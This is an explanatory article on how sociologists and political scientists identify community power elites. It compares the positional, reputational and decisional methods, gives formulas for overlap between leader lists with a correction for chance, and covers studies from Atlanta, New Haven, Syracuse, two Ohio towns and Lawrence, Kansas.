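# Measuring power in cities with several methods and large samples

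## What these studies measure and why one method was not enough

Community power research is the study, within sociology and political science, of who shapes public affairs in a town or city. Community power is the ability to affect decisions on matters that concern the whole place, or to keep such matters from ever coming up for decision. A mayor who pushes a redevelopment scheme past a reluctant council has this power, as does a bank whose known dislike of a tax stops anyone from proposing it. The field took its modern form in the United States, where two books seemed to give opposite answers: the sociologist Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953), on Atlanta, and the political scientist Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), on New Haven, Connecticut.

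A few years before the New Haven book, Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), had tried to pin the idea down. Power there is a relation: one actor, A, has power over another, B, so far as A can bring B to act in a way that B otherwise would not. The amount of power, M, is a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance if the president does not. Then M is 0.3. An M of zero means that A makes no difference.

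Almost nobody can fill in this formula for a real city. A researcher may learn that a banker telephoned before the council voted, but cannot observe the same vote without the call. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as offices held or battles won, and Dahl expected these working definitions to diverge. He also saw no valid way to add up power over different things. For example, a professor can get ten students to take an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the police can stop about half the students who park near the professor's office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought any judgment about which has more power would be arbitrary unless one first treats the two relations as comparable. The same problem arises when one person is strong on school budgets and another on land clearance. One way to avoid it is to count the fields in which a person has influence instead of calculating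 a single score for power.

### Three ways to find the powerful

Each of the three classic methods produces a leader list, the set of people or organisations that a researcher using it identifies as powerful in one city.

The positional method starts from formal offices. Hoffmann-Lange (2018) describes the steps in *Methods of Elite Identification*. The researcher decides roughly how many people to include, chooses the sectors that matter, picks the most important organisations in each, and lists who holds the top posts. Dahl drew up similar lists as background to his main study. According to the sociologist G. William Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, a hostile but detailed account, Dahl's 238 "economic notables" were the heads of corporations with the fifty highest property assessments in the city, owners of property assessed at $250,000 or more, people who sat on three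 or more boards of sizeable firms, and every director of a New Haven bank. Anyone with the same records can rebuild such a list, but it does not show whether a given bank director ever used the position, and it leaves out people who hold no office but whom everybody consults.

In the reputational method, the researcher asks people who ought to know who a city's leaders are. Domhoff's *Atlanta* describes how Hunter used the method in that city. Hunter started with 175 names in four sets. The Chamber of Commerce supplied the names of business leaders, the League of Women Voters those of government officials, the Community Council those of civic leaders, and newspaper reporters and civic figures those of "society" leaders. A panel of 14 well-informed professionals picked the top leaders from these sets, and Hunter kept the 40 people with the most votes. He was able to interview 27 of the 40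 and asked them, among other things, who the most important leaders were. He then added five people from outside the list who had received four or more nominations. Rice (1982) calls this a two-step procedure in *Who Rules in Local Communities*. In the one-step version, informants name the leaders directly, with no panel choosing from a compiled list.

The decisional method traces actual decisions back to the people who made them. Dahl chose three issue areas, or fields of decisions in which to trace influence: party nominations, public education and urban renewal. In education he followed eight decisions, including an eye-testing programme and new procedures for promoting teachers. He used interviews, documents, newspapers and direct observation to establish who took part in each decision and who prevailed. He counted a person as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or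 vetoed a proposal. Hoffmann-Lange reports that he found 50 top leaders and 1,063 sub-leaders. Of the top leaders, 27 had succeeded once, 20 had succeeded more than once in a single issue area, and only three had succeeded in more than one issue area. Among the sub-leaders, 32 (about 3 per cent) had been active in more than one issue area.

The methods overlap in practice. Hunter's reputational study had a positional first stage, because its 175 names came from lists of organisational leaders, and most decisional studies have also begun with a list of office-holders. Still, each method tends to identify different kinds of people. Penn State Extension's *Identifying Local Power Structures to Facilitate Community Development*, a guide for people who work with local communities, associates the positional approach with visible heads of institutions, the reputational approach with leaders of general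 standing (including some who stay out of sight), and the decision-making approach with specialised activists.

### What Atlanta and New Haven seemed to show

Power is centralised when few actors hold it across many issues, and dispersed when many actors hold it and they differ from issue to issue. How many actors hold power on one issue is a separate question from whether the same actors hold it on others.

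New Haven is a good reason to distinguish how concentrated power is within each field from how much the powerful groups overlap across fields. In a city of about 160,000 people, *Who Governs?* describes only a tiny group with great direct influence in any one field. Dahl called the system pluralist because these groups barely overlapped, which he attributed to a century-long change in who held which resources. Before 1840, the same few families had wealth, education, public office and religious authority, a pattern he called cumulative inequality. By the 1950s, different sets of people had the money, the social standing and the votes.

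In Atlanta, by contrast, most of the people Hunter interviewed believed that a small number of men ran the city, mainly owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the largest businesses. When asked who would best head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 gave the same name. Yet Hunter doubted that power in the city formed a single pyramid. He described several overlapping "crowds" of businessmen, and different men took the lead on different matters.

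Researchers who saw one small group in charge were called elitists, and those who saw many were called pluralists. Robert Presthus, whom Rice quotes, suspected that the quarrel was partly about words, with sociologists finding monopoly and calling it elitism while political scientists found oligopoly and gave it the more flattering name of pluralism. He was probably right in part, but even if Hunter and Dahl had used the same terms, neither's book could have refuted the other's, because they had used different methods in different cities.

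A simple model makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that a study's result is a score for how centralised power is, and that

score = true centralisation of the city + bias of the method + error

Ignoring error, the gap between Hunter's score for Atlanta and Dahl's score for New Haven is the difference between the cities plus the difference between the two methods' biases, and the scores alone can't separate the two. If, to use invented figures, Atlanta scored 8 on a ten-point scale and New Haven scored 3, the five-point gap could come entirely from the cities, entirely from the methods, or from any mixture of the two.

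John Walton argued that an investigator's discipline tended to determine the method, and that the method in turn tended to determine the picture of power that emerged. Rice notes that Terry Clark and colleagues took the opposite view. If Walton was right, more studies of the same kind would not have helped much. Dahl had acknowledged the limits of a single case, writing that by concentrating on one community he could do no more than "explore" the question.

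### Two designs that pull city and method apart

Laid out as a table, the two books occupy opposite corners.

| | Reputational method | Decisional method |
|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | Hunter (1953): a small circle, mostly businessmen | Neither book |
| **New Haven** | Neither book | Dahl (1961): 50 top leaders, three of them successful in more than one field |

One remedy is triangulation, which means measuring the same thing in the same city by methods with different weaknesses and comparing the results. Because the city is the same, a persistent gap between the lists of leaders must come from the methods, either because they make errors or because they pick up different sides of power. Clelland (1960), in *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City*, compared the holders of the top posts in major businesses in Lansing, Michigan, with the leaders named by a panel of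 expert judges. According to Rice, L. Vaughn Blankenship used reputation and decisions together in two small communities in New York State and found considerable overlap between the results.

The fieldwork for both methods has to fall in the same years, though. Dahl found that before 1953 New Haven had separate chiefs, each with his own sphere, and soon after had a coalition centred on Mayor Richard Lee. Two methods used there a few years apart could therefore have disagreed and both been right. We also can't tell from a single row whether Lansing is more centralised than other places, or whether the methods would differ by as much elsewhere. Even when two lists agree, they will have the same omissions if both came from the same roster of office-holders.

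The other remedy is to use one standard instrument in many cities, asking the same kinds of informant the same questions about the same issue areas. The National Opinion Research Center later used this design in a survey of fifty-one American cities. If the instrument's bias is the same everywhere, it does not affect comparisons between cities. An instrument that overstates centralisation by two points in every city still ranks the cities correctly. But if it overstates by four points in large cities, where informants see less of what goes on, and by one point in small ones, large cities will look more centralised than small ones even if they are not, and the results from that instrument alone will not reveal the error.

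Researchers need to use both methods in both cities so they can compare the gap between methods in Atlanta with the gap in New Haven. If the gaps match, the bias is probably constant and the quicker method will do for comparing cities. If they don't match, either the methods work differently in different places or the scores are noisy, and researchers can tell which only by repeating the measurements. The obstacle is time, since Dahl's inquiry into one city took several years, whereas a panel of judges and a few dozen interviews take far less.

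### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same answer when someone repeats it or another observer applies it. Positional rosters are quite reliable, as long as the researcher writes down the selection rules. The reputational method has proved more reliable than its critics expected. William D'Antonio and Eugene Erickson judged it highly reliable after a five-year study of two cities on the U.S.-Mexico border, and a later repeat in Atlanta found most of Hunter's top names again. When repeats are that far apart, high agreement is easier to interpret than low agreement, which may reflect an unreliable measure, a real change in who matters, or both.

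The weak point of the decisional method is the choice of decisions. Two researchers who agree about who won a fight over school libraries may disagree about whether the fight was worth studying. Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, proposed criteria for picking key issues, including how the outcome affects people, how much of the community's resources it distributes, and how drastically it changes the existing distribution. These criteria narrow the choice, but they do not settle how many decisions to study or what span of years to draw them from.

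Validity is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and a perfectly reliable list can fail on this count. Dahl's rosters are a neat case. Besides the 238 economic notables he listed 231 "social notables", whom he identified by their attendance at a debutante ball in any of three years. Only 24 people were on both lists, about a tenth of the economic notables, which suggested that business leaders and high society were largely different people. Domhoff took the same 238 names but defined the upper class by membership of any of three social clubs, and 43 per cent of them qualified. Anyone could repeat either count. They disagree about what being upper class in New Haven consisted of, and no amount of careful counting settles that. (Domhoff's net was also much wider, some 1,350 families, so part of the rise is a matter of sheer numbers.)

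The question is harder for power itself, because power has several sides. A list built from decisions is incomplete under the definition at the head of this section, because it cannot include someone whose influence lies in keeping matters from being decided. A reputational list can include that person, but it records opinions about power, and 14 judges who read the same newspaper could all agree and be wrong. William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, responded by making a narrower claim for the reputational method. He argued that it identifies people who have a reputation, which is a stable resource for persuading others whether or not they have used it.

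Two reasonable measures of power can give quite different results. In a study of a medium-sized West German city, Franz Urban Pappi compared people's reputation for power with how central they were in the network of communication among leaders. Hoffmann-Lange reports that the correlation was 0.43, so each measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Pappi concluded that the two measures capture different aspects of influence. That may well be right, but two noisy measures of the same thing could also produce a correlation of this size.

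## Drawing up several leader lists in one city and comparing them

Pappi had two scores for each person and could correlate them. A simpler way to compare two methods is to draw up a leader list with each and measure their overlap, the share of names that the lists have in common. Guseman and Hall (1977), in *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning*, collected results for twenty American communities where researchers had used both the reputational and the decisional method. The share of people with a reputation for leadership who had also been leaders in actual decisions was 19 per cent in Oberlin and 100 per cent in the town known as Cibola.

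Differences that large could reflect real differences between towns, but they could also come from the many choices researchers make in arriving at the percentage.

### Drawing up the lists

The researcher first has to decide where the city ends. Given and Mitchell, in *Community Power Structure* (1971), studied two small towns in southern Ohio under the pseudonyms Riverview and Newtown. In Newtown, eight people received enough nominations to count as influential. One of them owned a brick plant in the town but lived in a smaller community nearby, so Given and Mitchell left him out of the main analysis. He had more nominations than three of the people they kept. A positional list of Newtown's main employers would have included him, and the two methods would then have appeared to disagree entirely because of a rule about residence.

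Keeping the lists to the same years is difficult because the methods cover different periods. A roster of offices describes a single date, whereas a set of decisions may stretch over several years. Reputations form and fade slowly, and the two people whom Newtown's respondents mentioned most often no longer seemed to be active in the town's affairs. A gap of ten years between lists is certainly too long. Guseman and Hall cite a study of reputed black leaders in Providence, Rhode Island, in which only three of ten were still on the list a decade later.

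Guseman and Hall recommend drawing up the positional list from an inventory of local agencies, churches, businesses and schools. They add a small survey that asks residents which organisations they have belonged to, and held office in, over the past five years. Anyone above average in both memberships and offices counts as a leader. This rule favours people who join organisations. Riverview's bank president, who also had important positions in two of the town's largest businesses, told Given and Mitchell that he belonged to no organisations and was more effective behind the scenes. He would rank high on a list of business posts but would not appear on a list of club officers.

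To draw up the reputational list, the researcher needs informants and a question to ask them. In the Ohio towns, the county agricultural agents suggested knowledgeable people to act as judges. Interviewers asked the judges who was important in causing things to happen, or in keeping things from happening. The second half of the question prompts judges to name people who block proposals.

Guseman and Hall add a "snowball" step, in which the researcher interviews the people nominated, then the people they nominate, until no new names come up. If the interviews start in one social circle, they can easily stay there, but in some places the starting point may matter little. Preston, Spiekerman and Guseman (1972), in *The Identification of Leadership in Two Texas Communities*, found few "concealed" leaders, whom the key influentials ranked higher than lower-ranking influentials did, and few "symbolic"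 leaders, whom the key influentials ranked lower. The two towns were small but very different in population and economy.

For the decisional list, Guseman and Hall would gather issues from informants, public meetings and local newspapers, and keep those that matter to the locality and have broad objectives. The researcher would then interview the main actors on each issue and ask who else took part, again continuing until the names repeat.

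To separate leaders from people who merely turned up, the researchers divide each project into five phases: initiating it, organising sponsors, setting goals, recruiting support and carrying out the work. They measure a person's influence on a project by the number of phases in which he or she was active, and a person's scope by the number of fields in which he or she led. The number of issues studied also affects who is listed. A list based on a single controversy consists of the people who fought over it, many of whom would not appear on a list of the city's general leaders even if both lists were flawless. Adding issues brings in more people, including minor figures if the added issues are minor.

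Each of these methods produces many marginal names, so each list needs a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can greatly change the list's length. In "East Side", a black neighbourhood of a large Texas city where the state planned to widen a freeway, Guseman and Hall interviewed 70 residents and 20 activists, who together named 52 influential leaders. Only nine of the 52 had two or more mentions, and only six had three or more.

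Polsby saw this problem in Hunter's work. As Rice recounts, his first two questions were how many top leaders there are and what distinguishes them from the rest. Researchers have tried several answers:

- **A line at the average.** Guseman and Hall take everyone with at least two nominations, work out the mean number of nominations in that group, and use the mean as the boundary between key leaders and lesser ones.
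- **A fixed number of mentions.** Given and Mitchell required four in both Ohio towns. But they interviewed 18 people in Riverview and 26 in Newtown, so four mentions were 22 per cent of the possible total in one town and 15 per cent in the other. If Newtown had had to meet Riverview's 22 per cent, three of the six people they analysed there would have dropped out.
- **A fixed percentage of mentions.** This looks fairer, but *An Integrative Analysis of Voluntary Associational Leadership and Reputational Influence* (1965), a comparison of four towns, found that the larger the town, the more people received any given proportion of the nominations. The same percentage therefore gives a longer list in a larger town.
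- **A second round of ranking.** Charles Bonjean asked everyone on the compiled list to choose and rank the most influential people. According to Rice, he claimed that this did away with the arbitrary cut-off. It does give a better order, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking the leaders go.

A researcher can also take the same number of names from the top of every list. This makes overlaps much easier to interpret, but the researcher can then no longer use the length of a list as evidence of how many leaders the city has.

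### Counting the shared names

Matching names across lists requires written rules. A charity may list a woman under her husband's initials while an informant uses her first name, and missing that match lowers the measured overlap. The researcher also has to decide whether to match people or organisations. If a bank changes presidents between the vote and the interviews, the two lists will match on the bank but not on the person. These details matter a great deal with short lists, because one name on a list of six changes the overlap by 17 percentage points.

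Let R be the number of names on the reputational list, D the number on the decisional list, and S the number on both. There are three common ways to turn S into a percentage:

share of the reputational list = S / R

share of the decisional list = S / D

share of all distinct names = S / (R + D − S)

Suppose that each list has 40 names and that 16 are on both. The first two formulas give 16/40, or 40 per cent. The third divides 16 by the number of different people on the two lists together, which is 40 + 40 − 16 = 64, and gives 25 per cent. One study may therefore report 40 per cent and another 25 per cent for the same result.

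The formulas diverge further when the lists differ in length. A list of 80 names and a list of 20 can share at most 20, so the overlap cannot exceed 25 per cent of the long list. The four-town comparison deals with this by giving the maximum possible overlap next to the actual one. Dividing S by the length of the shorter list has the same effect.

Where a study gives S/R and S/D but no list lengths, it is still possible to work out the share of distinct names. Call the two percentages a and b, written as decimals. Then R/S is 1/a and D/S is 1/b, and so

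share of all distinct names = 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

None of these figures allows for luck. If two people each picked 40 names at random from the same pool of 500, each name on the first list would have an 8 per cent chance of being on the second, and the lists would share 3.2 names on average. In general, the number expected by chance is

E = R × D / N

where N is the number of people eligible for the lists. Against an expectation of 3.2, sixteen shared names are strong evidence that the methods agree on something. But if the pool has only 100 people, E is 40 × 40 / 100 = 16. The same 40 per cent overlap is then exactly what two random draws would produce on average.

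One way to correct for this is to ask how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two methods achieved:

corrected agreement = (S − E) / (maximum possible S − E)

With a pool of 500 this is (16 − 3.2) / (40 − 3.2), or about 35 per cent. With a pool of 100 it is zero. (For lists of equal length, the formula gives the same answer as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters.)

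N, the size of the pool, is hard to choose. If the pool is every adult in a large city, chance agreement is practically zero and almost any overlap looks impressive, even though most of those adults had no realistic prospect of appearing on either list. Hunter's panel in Atlanta chose from 175 names, and two random lists of 40 from that roster would share about nine. A snowball sample has no fixed pool. It seems best to calculate the correction for both a narrow pool and a wide one and report both results. The correction removes only chance agreement, not agreement that comes from shared sources.

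### Reputation and actual decisions

The best-known comparison comes from Syracuse, New York. In *Locating leaders in local communities*, Freeman, Fararo and Bloomberg (1963), working with Morris Sunshine, compared several ways of identifying leaders. Freeman (1968) also wrote a book on local leadership, *Patterns of local community leadership*. The Syracuse study covered 39 decisions, more than any other in Guseman and Hall's collection. One-third of the reputed leaders were also leaders in decisions, and the same was true in reverse. The two lists must therefore have been about the same length, and about 20 per cent of all the distinct names were on both.

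That is a poor match. Too broad a choice of issues might explain it, but too narrow a choice hardly could, because there were 39 decisions. Some of them were probably fairly routine, so a count of participation could favour people whose jobs took them to many meetings.

Presthus (1964), in *Men at the top*, used both methods in two small New York communities that he called Edgewood and Riverview (not the Ohio town). Each had between 5,000 and 10,000 people, and he studied five decisions in each. The overlap was 43 per cent in Edgewood and 64 per cent in Riverview, again in both directions. Because one investigator studied the same number of decisions in both places, this gap is more likely than most gaps between studies to reflect differences between the towns. It may still amount to only a few people. If every list had 14 names, for instance, 43 per cent would mean six shared names and 64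 per cent would mean nine.

The two small communities that Blankenship studied were also in New York State. Rice does not name them, but they may well be Edgewood and Riverview, so it is safer to count the two reports as one piece of evidence.

The table shows the sixteen communities for which Guseman and Hall give both percentages. The last column is the result of applying the formula above to the previous two columns.

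| Community | Decisions studied | Shared names ÷ reputational list | Shared names ÷ decisional list | Shared names ÷ all distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse | 39 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Petropolis | 18 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Metroville | 23 | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| East Side | 1 | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| Farmersville | 12 | 46% | 54% | 33% |
| Oiltown | 15 | 50% | 59% | 37% |
| Cibola | 2 | 100% | close to 100% | close to 100% |
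| Community C | 5 | 22% | 69% | 20% |
| Community D | 5 | 20% | 67% | 18% |
| Community E | 3 | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| Bennington | 3 | 35% | 85% | 33% |
| Oretown | 8 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Edgewood | 5 | 43% | 43% | 27% |
| Riverview (New York) | 5 | 64% | 64% | 47% |
| Oberlin | 12 | 19% | 75% | 18% |
| Farmdale | 14 | 94% | 100% | 94% |

The other four communities have only one of the two percentages, and for Atlanta and El Paso it is a range across separate decisions.

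The measured overlap between reputed and decisional leaders depends on which list is the denominator. At least half of the reputed leaders were also decisional leaders in eight of the sixteen communities, while at least half of the decisional leaders were also reputed leaders in thirteen. The second count is higher because the reputational list was longer in ten communities. Oberlin is the extreme case. Its percentages fit, for example, a reputational list of 79 and a decisional list of 20 with 15 names in common. The same data could be used to criticize the reputational method, because fewer than one in five of its leaders had led anything, or to defend it, because it identified three-quarters of the people who had.

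Measuring overlap as a share of all the distinct names across the two lists avoids choosing one list as the baseline. On this measure, the median of the sixteen results is about one-third, so a typical study had two people named by only one method for every person named by both.

Community size and the number of decisions do not explain the spread. Syracuse, Petropolis and Metroville all had more than 100,000 people, yet their overlaps range from 20 to 88 per cent of distinct names. The investigator seems to matter more. Robert Agger, Daniel Goldrich and Bert Swanson studied Petropolis, Metroville, Oretown and Farmdale, the only four places with 100 per cent in the decisional column, which means that everyone who led on a decision also had a reputation as a leader. Farmdale had fewer than 5,000 people, and a village and two cities are unlikely to share this result by chance, so something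 in the team's procedure probably contributed. The investigator cannot be the whole explanation, because Douglas Fox's results also varied. He studied Communities C, D and E, and the share of reputed leaders who were also decisional leaders was about a fifth in two of them and more than half in the third.

High overlap figures from very small towns need a further discount because some of the overlap is due to chance. If only 60 people in a town ever take part in public affairs and each list names 30 of them, chance alone would produce an overlap of 50 per cent on average. Correcting the table for chance would require the length of each list and the size of each town's pool, which the percentages do not show.

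### Reputation and formal office

Reputation appears to agree with position more closely than with participation in decisions. In the studies that Guseman and Hall reviewed, the people whom informants considered powerful also held visible positions of authority "in the vast majority of cases". Guseman and Hall give no figure for this agreement, but they contrast it with the results for decisions, which varied widely.

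Some of this agreement comes from the reputational method itself. A reputational study that begins with a roster of organisational leaders, as Hunter's did, will mostly return organisational leaders. Informants are often chosen because they hold prominent posts, and they may know other office-holders best. People who have never watched a decision being made may also infer influence from a title.

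The agreement between lists also depends on which list one starts from. All six reputed influentials in the Ohio Riverview held a post in a bank, in a sizeable business or on the board of the local hospital, so everyone on the reputational list also held a formal position. But the city manager received only two mentions as a general influential, and the city commissioners were mentioned only once. A positional list that gave due weight to government would therefore have included several people with almost no reputation for influence.

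The results also depend on which offices are counted. The four-town comparison matched reputed influentials against the formal leaders of voluntary associations, and the relationship was hard to predict. *An Integrative Analysis of Voluntary Associational Leadership and Reputational Influence* concludes that one cannot assume in advance what part voluntary groups play in a community's general leadership, and recommends combining the positional and reputational methods. This is compatible with the broader finding, because a city's informants may have good reason to treat the president of the largest bank differently from the president of a social club, even though both are positional leaders.

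In Riverview, ten of the 18 people interviewed named the Chamber of Commerce as the most influential organisation. But five of the six reputed influentials said that no organisation in the town was influential and that a group of individuals working behind the scenes got things done. A positional list that started from the Chamber's officers would have relied on a view of the town that most of its reputed leaders rejected.

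### Following reputed leaders through two Ohio towns

Given and Mitchell drew up a short reputational list in each town and then looked for signs that the people on it had influence in four fields: business, civic organisations, schools and local government. They hypothesised that these people would have influence in all four. They did not calculate an overlap between lists.

In Riverview, nine judges supplied the first set of names. The researchers interviewed 18 of the people with two or more nominations, and six of them received at least four mentions as general influentials. Given and Mitchell judged that these six had influence in all four fields. They controlled much of the town's business, and one was president of the school board. The city manager said that officials talked to "the top leaders" before making final decisions on important matters. Two of the six chaired the local Republican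 and Democratic parties and had mobilised both behind a referendum that changed the structure of the city's government.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The account of the referendum came from one of the two men who took credit for it. In education, the evidence was the school board president's position and the fact that 13 of 18 people named him as influential in school matters, which is also evidence of reputation. The city manager's remark is better evidence because he was not one of the six, but he did not say who the top leaders were. The Riverview result therefore shows that several indirect signs pointed to the same six people, but not that they won a representative set of decisions.

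In Newtown, by contrast, Given and Mitchell rejected their hypothesis. Eight judges named 34 people, the researchers interviewed 26 of them, and eight people received at least four mentions. Six remained after excluding the owner of the brick plant and one person who was ill during the interviews. The schools seemed to run independently of these six. Of the 26 people interviewed, 24 named the school superintendent as influential in education, and he was not one of the six. Three of the six sat on the city council or served as mayor, but the council was somewhat removed from the town's more active projects. In business, several of the six held posts that depended on a man who no longer lived in the town.

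The most active people Given and Mitchell found were on two informal committees. One spent several evenings visiting workers from the brick company at home to avert a strike. The other obtained federal approval for a technical training centre before presenting the plan to the Chamber of Commerce. The local bank president organised both committees, and he was the only one of the six who served on either. On this evidence the reputational method failed badly in Newtown, and Given and Mitchell attribute part of the failure to the time new leaders need to acquire a reputation.

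The cut-off was also partly responsible. Besides the bank president, the study identifies four committee members by number. Each of the four had at least two nominations from the judges, but the researchers dropped them because they kept only people with four or more mentions as general influentials. A cut-off of two mentions would have put all five identified committee members on the reputational list, along with almost thirty other people. Even that list would have been incomplete, since according to Given and Mitchell the method missed several other committee members.

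## Deciding whether low agreement is error or different kinds of power

The committee members missing from Newtown's reputational list may have been left off because the list measured power badly. Or the list may have measured general standing in the town reasonably well, and these members did not yet have it. The same two explanations could apply to Syracuse, where only a third of the reputed leaders had also led in decisions.

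If low agreement is due to error, the methods all measure the same thing, but inaccurately. If it reflects different kinds of power, the methods measure different things, and their lists would differ even if every measurement were perfect. *Power, Pluralism, and Local Politics* (1963) is an early argument for the second explanation, attributing the conflicting results to conflicting assumptions about what was being studied. Reputational researchers, mostly sociologists, saw the community as a system of action and examined the roles within it. Pluralists, mostly political scientists, saw it as a collection of individuals and tried to measure how much power each one held.

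The two readings lead to different predictions:

| What the researcher does | If the cause is error | If the methods measure different things |
|---|---|---|
| Adds informants and comparable issues, and matches names better | Agreement keeps rising | Agreement rises a little, then levels off |
| Repeats each method in the same year | Each list differs a good deal from its own repeat | Each list comes out much the same |
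| Uses the lists to predict events | Both lists predict the same events, one perhaps better than the other | Each list predicts something that the other does not |

Prediction is the most demanding of these tests. If reputed leaders could reliably raise money for a hospital while decisional leaders could reliably win council votes, it would be hard to argue that the two lists were just imprecise measures of the same kind of power. Low agreement can also reflect both error and different kinds of power, in which case better fieldwork would increase agreement but leave it well short of complete.

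### How far unreliability can lower agreement

To express reliability as a number, a researcher applies the same measure twice, independently, and correlates the two sets of scores. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between reputation and success in decisions is 0.8, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √0.30, or about 0.44. A strong relationship will therefore look much weaker than it is. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55.

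Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Pappi found a correlation of 0.43 between reputation and centrality in the West German city. If the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.79, and the two measures would capture nearly the same thing. If both were 0.9, it would be about 0.48, which would give much stronger support to Pappi's conclusion that the measures capture different aspects of influence.

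The accuracy of the correction depends on the quality of the repeat measurement. Informants who answer the same question a month later will mostly repeat themselves, which makes the reputational method look more reliable than it is. A new panel is a fairer test. For the decisional method, a second researcher has to choose a separate set of decisions rather than go through the same files, because the choice of decisions is the main source of error.

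The same logic applies to lists of names. Suppose two independent panels each list 40 people and share 24 names, two separate sets of decisions produce lists of 40 that share 22, and a reputational list and a decisional list share 16. Since repeating either method reproduces only 22 to 24 of the 40 names, most of the shortfall between the two methods is due to unreliability, and only a modest part could reflect different kinds of power.

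### Separating the method from the thing measured

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether two measures agree because they capture the same trait or because they use the same method. Their multitrait-multimethod table shows the correlations among at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The example below covers influence over schools and over urban renewal, using invented figures, with reliabilities in brackets.

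| | Schools, by reputation | Renewal, by reputation | Schools, by decisions | Renewal, by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Schools, by reputation** | (0.80) | | | |
| **Renewal, by reputation** | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| **Schools, by decisions** | 0.40 | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| **Renewal, by decisions** | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

The correlations of 0.40 are between measures of the same trait by different methods. As they should be, they are clearly above zero and above the correlations of 0.15, where both trait and method differ. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but the reputational method fails this test. People with a reputation for influence over schools tend to have one for renewal too (0.60), although influence over the two is only weakly correlated in the record of decisions (0.20). Informants may be crediting anyone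 prominent with power over everything. Correcting 0.40 for unreliability raises it only to 0.53, so random error does not explain all the disagreement between the methods.

Most community studies could not fill in such a table because they measured each trait with only one method. They measured standing by asking people and success by tracing decisions. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher would have to measure each trait in both ways. Standing could be measured from nominations and from records of whom officials consulted, and success from the record of decisions and from participants' accounts of who had won. If the two measures of standing agreed with each other better than with the measures of success, that would support the view that standing and success are different kinds of power. If instead the interview measures agreed with each other regardless of trait, the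 method would be producing the pattern.

This design also needs a score for every person on every measure, including zeros, and a large sample. With 40 leaders, an observed correlation of 0.44 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.66, which covers every correlation in the invented table.

### Reputation as a resource

*Reputation and resources in community politics* (Gamson, 1966) gives the best-known version of the dimension reading, based on Gamson's view of reputation as a resource. If people can hold this resource without using it, a poor match between reputed leaders and decision-makers does not discredit the reputational method. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger had suggested giving the method a decent burial. According to Rice, Gamson replied that a "decent convalescence" would be more fitting.

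He defended the method by asking others to judge it by how well it measures reputation, not by its connection with influence. That makes the list much easier to defend but less interesting to anyone who wants to know who gets their way. The list becomes interesting to them again if reputation helps people win when they use it, which a researcher can check.

Charles Bonjean's work suggests that methods may also give different results because people in a city disagree about who its leaders are. In Burlington, North Carolina, he distinguished three kinds of leaders: visible leaders, whom top and lower-ranking leaders name about equally often; concealed leaders, whom mainly top leaders name; and symbolic leaders, whom mainly lower-ranking leaders name. A list based on newspapers and public meetings could easily miss a concealed leader whom insiders would name. A symbolic leader could have a wide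 reputation without having led on anything.

Replications of Bonjean's study elsewhere gave mixed results. *Visible, Symbolic, and Concealed Leaders in a Kentucky County* (1972) describes a large rural county where leaders were more visible than in the places studied earlier and owed more of their standing to public office. Preston and colleagues found few concealed or symbolic leaders in their two Texas towns. They attributed this to the simplicity of small communities and concluded that the technique would be more valuable in larger ones.

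The Kentucky study classified only 14 leaders, too few to support a firm conclusion. Eight were visible, three concealed and three symbolic, and random error would tend to produce a similar pattern. If all 14 were equally well known to both groups of informants, some would still get more nominations from one group by chance, and each group would favor about as many leaders as the other. A better test is whether a fresh set of informants puts the same people in the same categories.

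Researchers can also be too quick to attribute low agreement to different kinds of power. Clark listed 15 dimensions of community power, including its visibility, the range of issues it covers and how efficiently people turn their resources into influence. With so many to choose from, a researcher can explain almost any disagreement after finding it. A researcher who names the relevant dimension before comparing the lists can at least test the explanation.

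### Taking part and getting one's way in Lawrence

The most useful evidence comes from Lawrence, Kansas, a university city of about 56,000 people. In *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power*, Schumaker (1991) followed 29 issues on the local agenda between 1977 and 1987, including several shopping malls, a parking lot and the closing of rural schools. He interviewed 36 officials and 203 other people, and drew on five surveys of residents. The issues were not a random sample because no complete list exists to draw from, and he thought controversial ones were probably overrepresented.

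Schumaker contacted the 100 people whom a reputational study had ranked as most influential in 1983. Only 45 per cent of those he reached said they had been directly involved in any of the 29 issues. Studying too few decisions can hardly explain this low figure. Some of the others may have worked quietly and preferred not to say so, but many were probably prominent people who had not taken part in these issues.

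He then separated taking part from getting one's way. For each issue, he asked participants how satisfied they were with the result, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated how far the outcome favoured those who wanted change:

policy change = (100 + supporters' mean satisfaction − opponents' mean satisfaction) / 2

If supporters averaged 75 and opponents 25, the score would be 75. Schumaker compared these scores with the share of each group that wanted the change. One group was the 35 "notables" whom informants in two reputational studies cited most often for their economic resources or social standing.

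| Group | Issues on which its majority got its way | Correlation with outcomes | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives | 88% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Residents | 72% | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Notables | 72% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Group leaders | 70% | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Other activists | 71% | 0.43 | −0.19 |
| Administrators | 65% | 0.33 | −0.24 |

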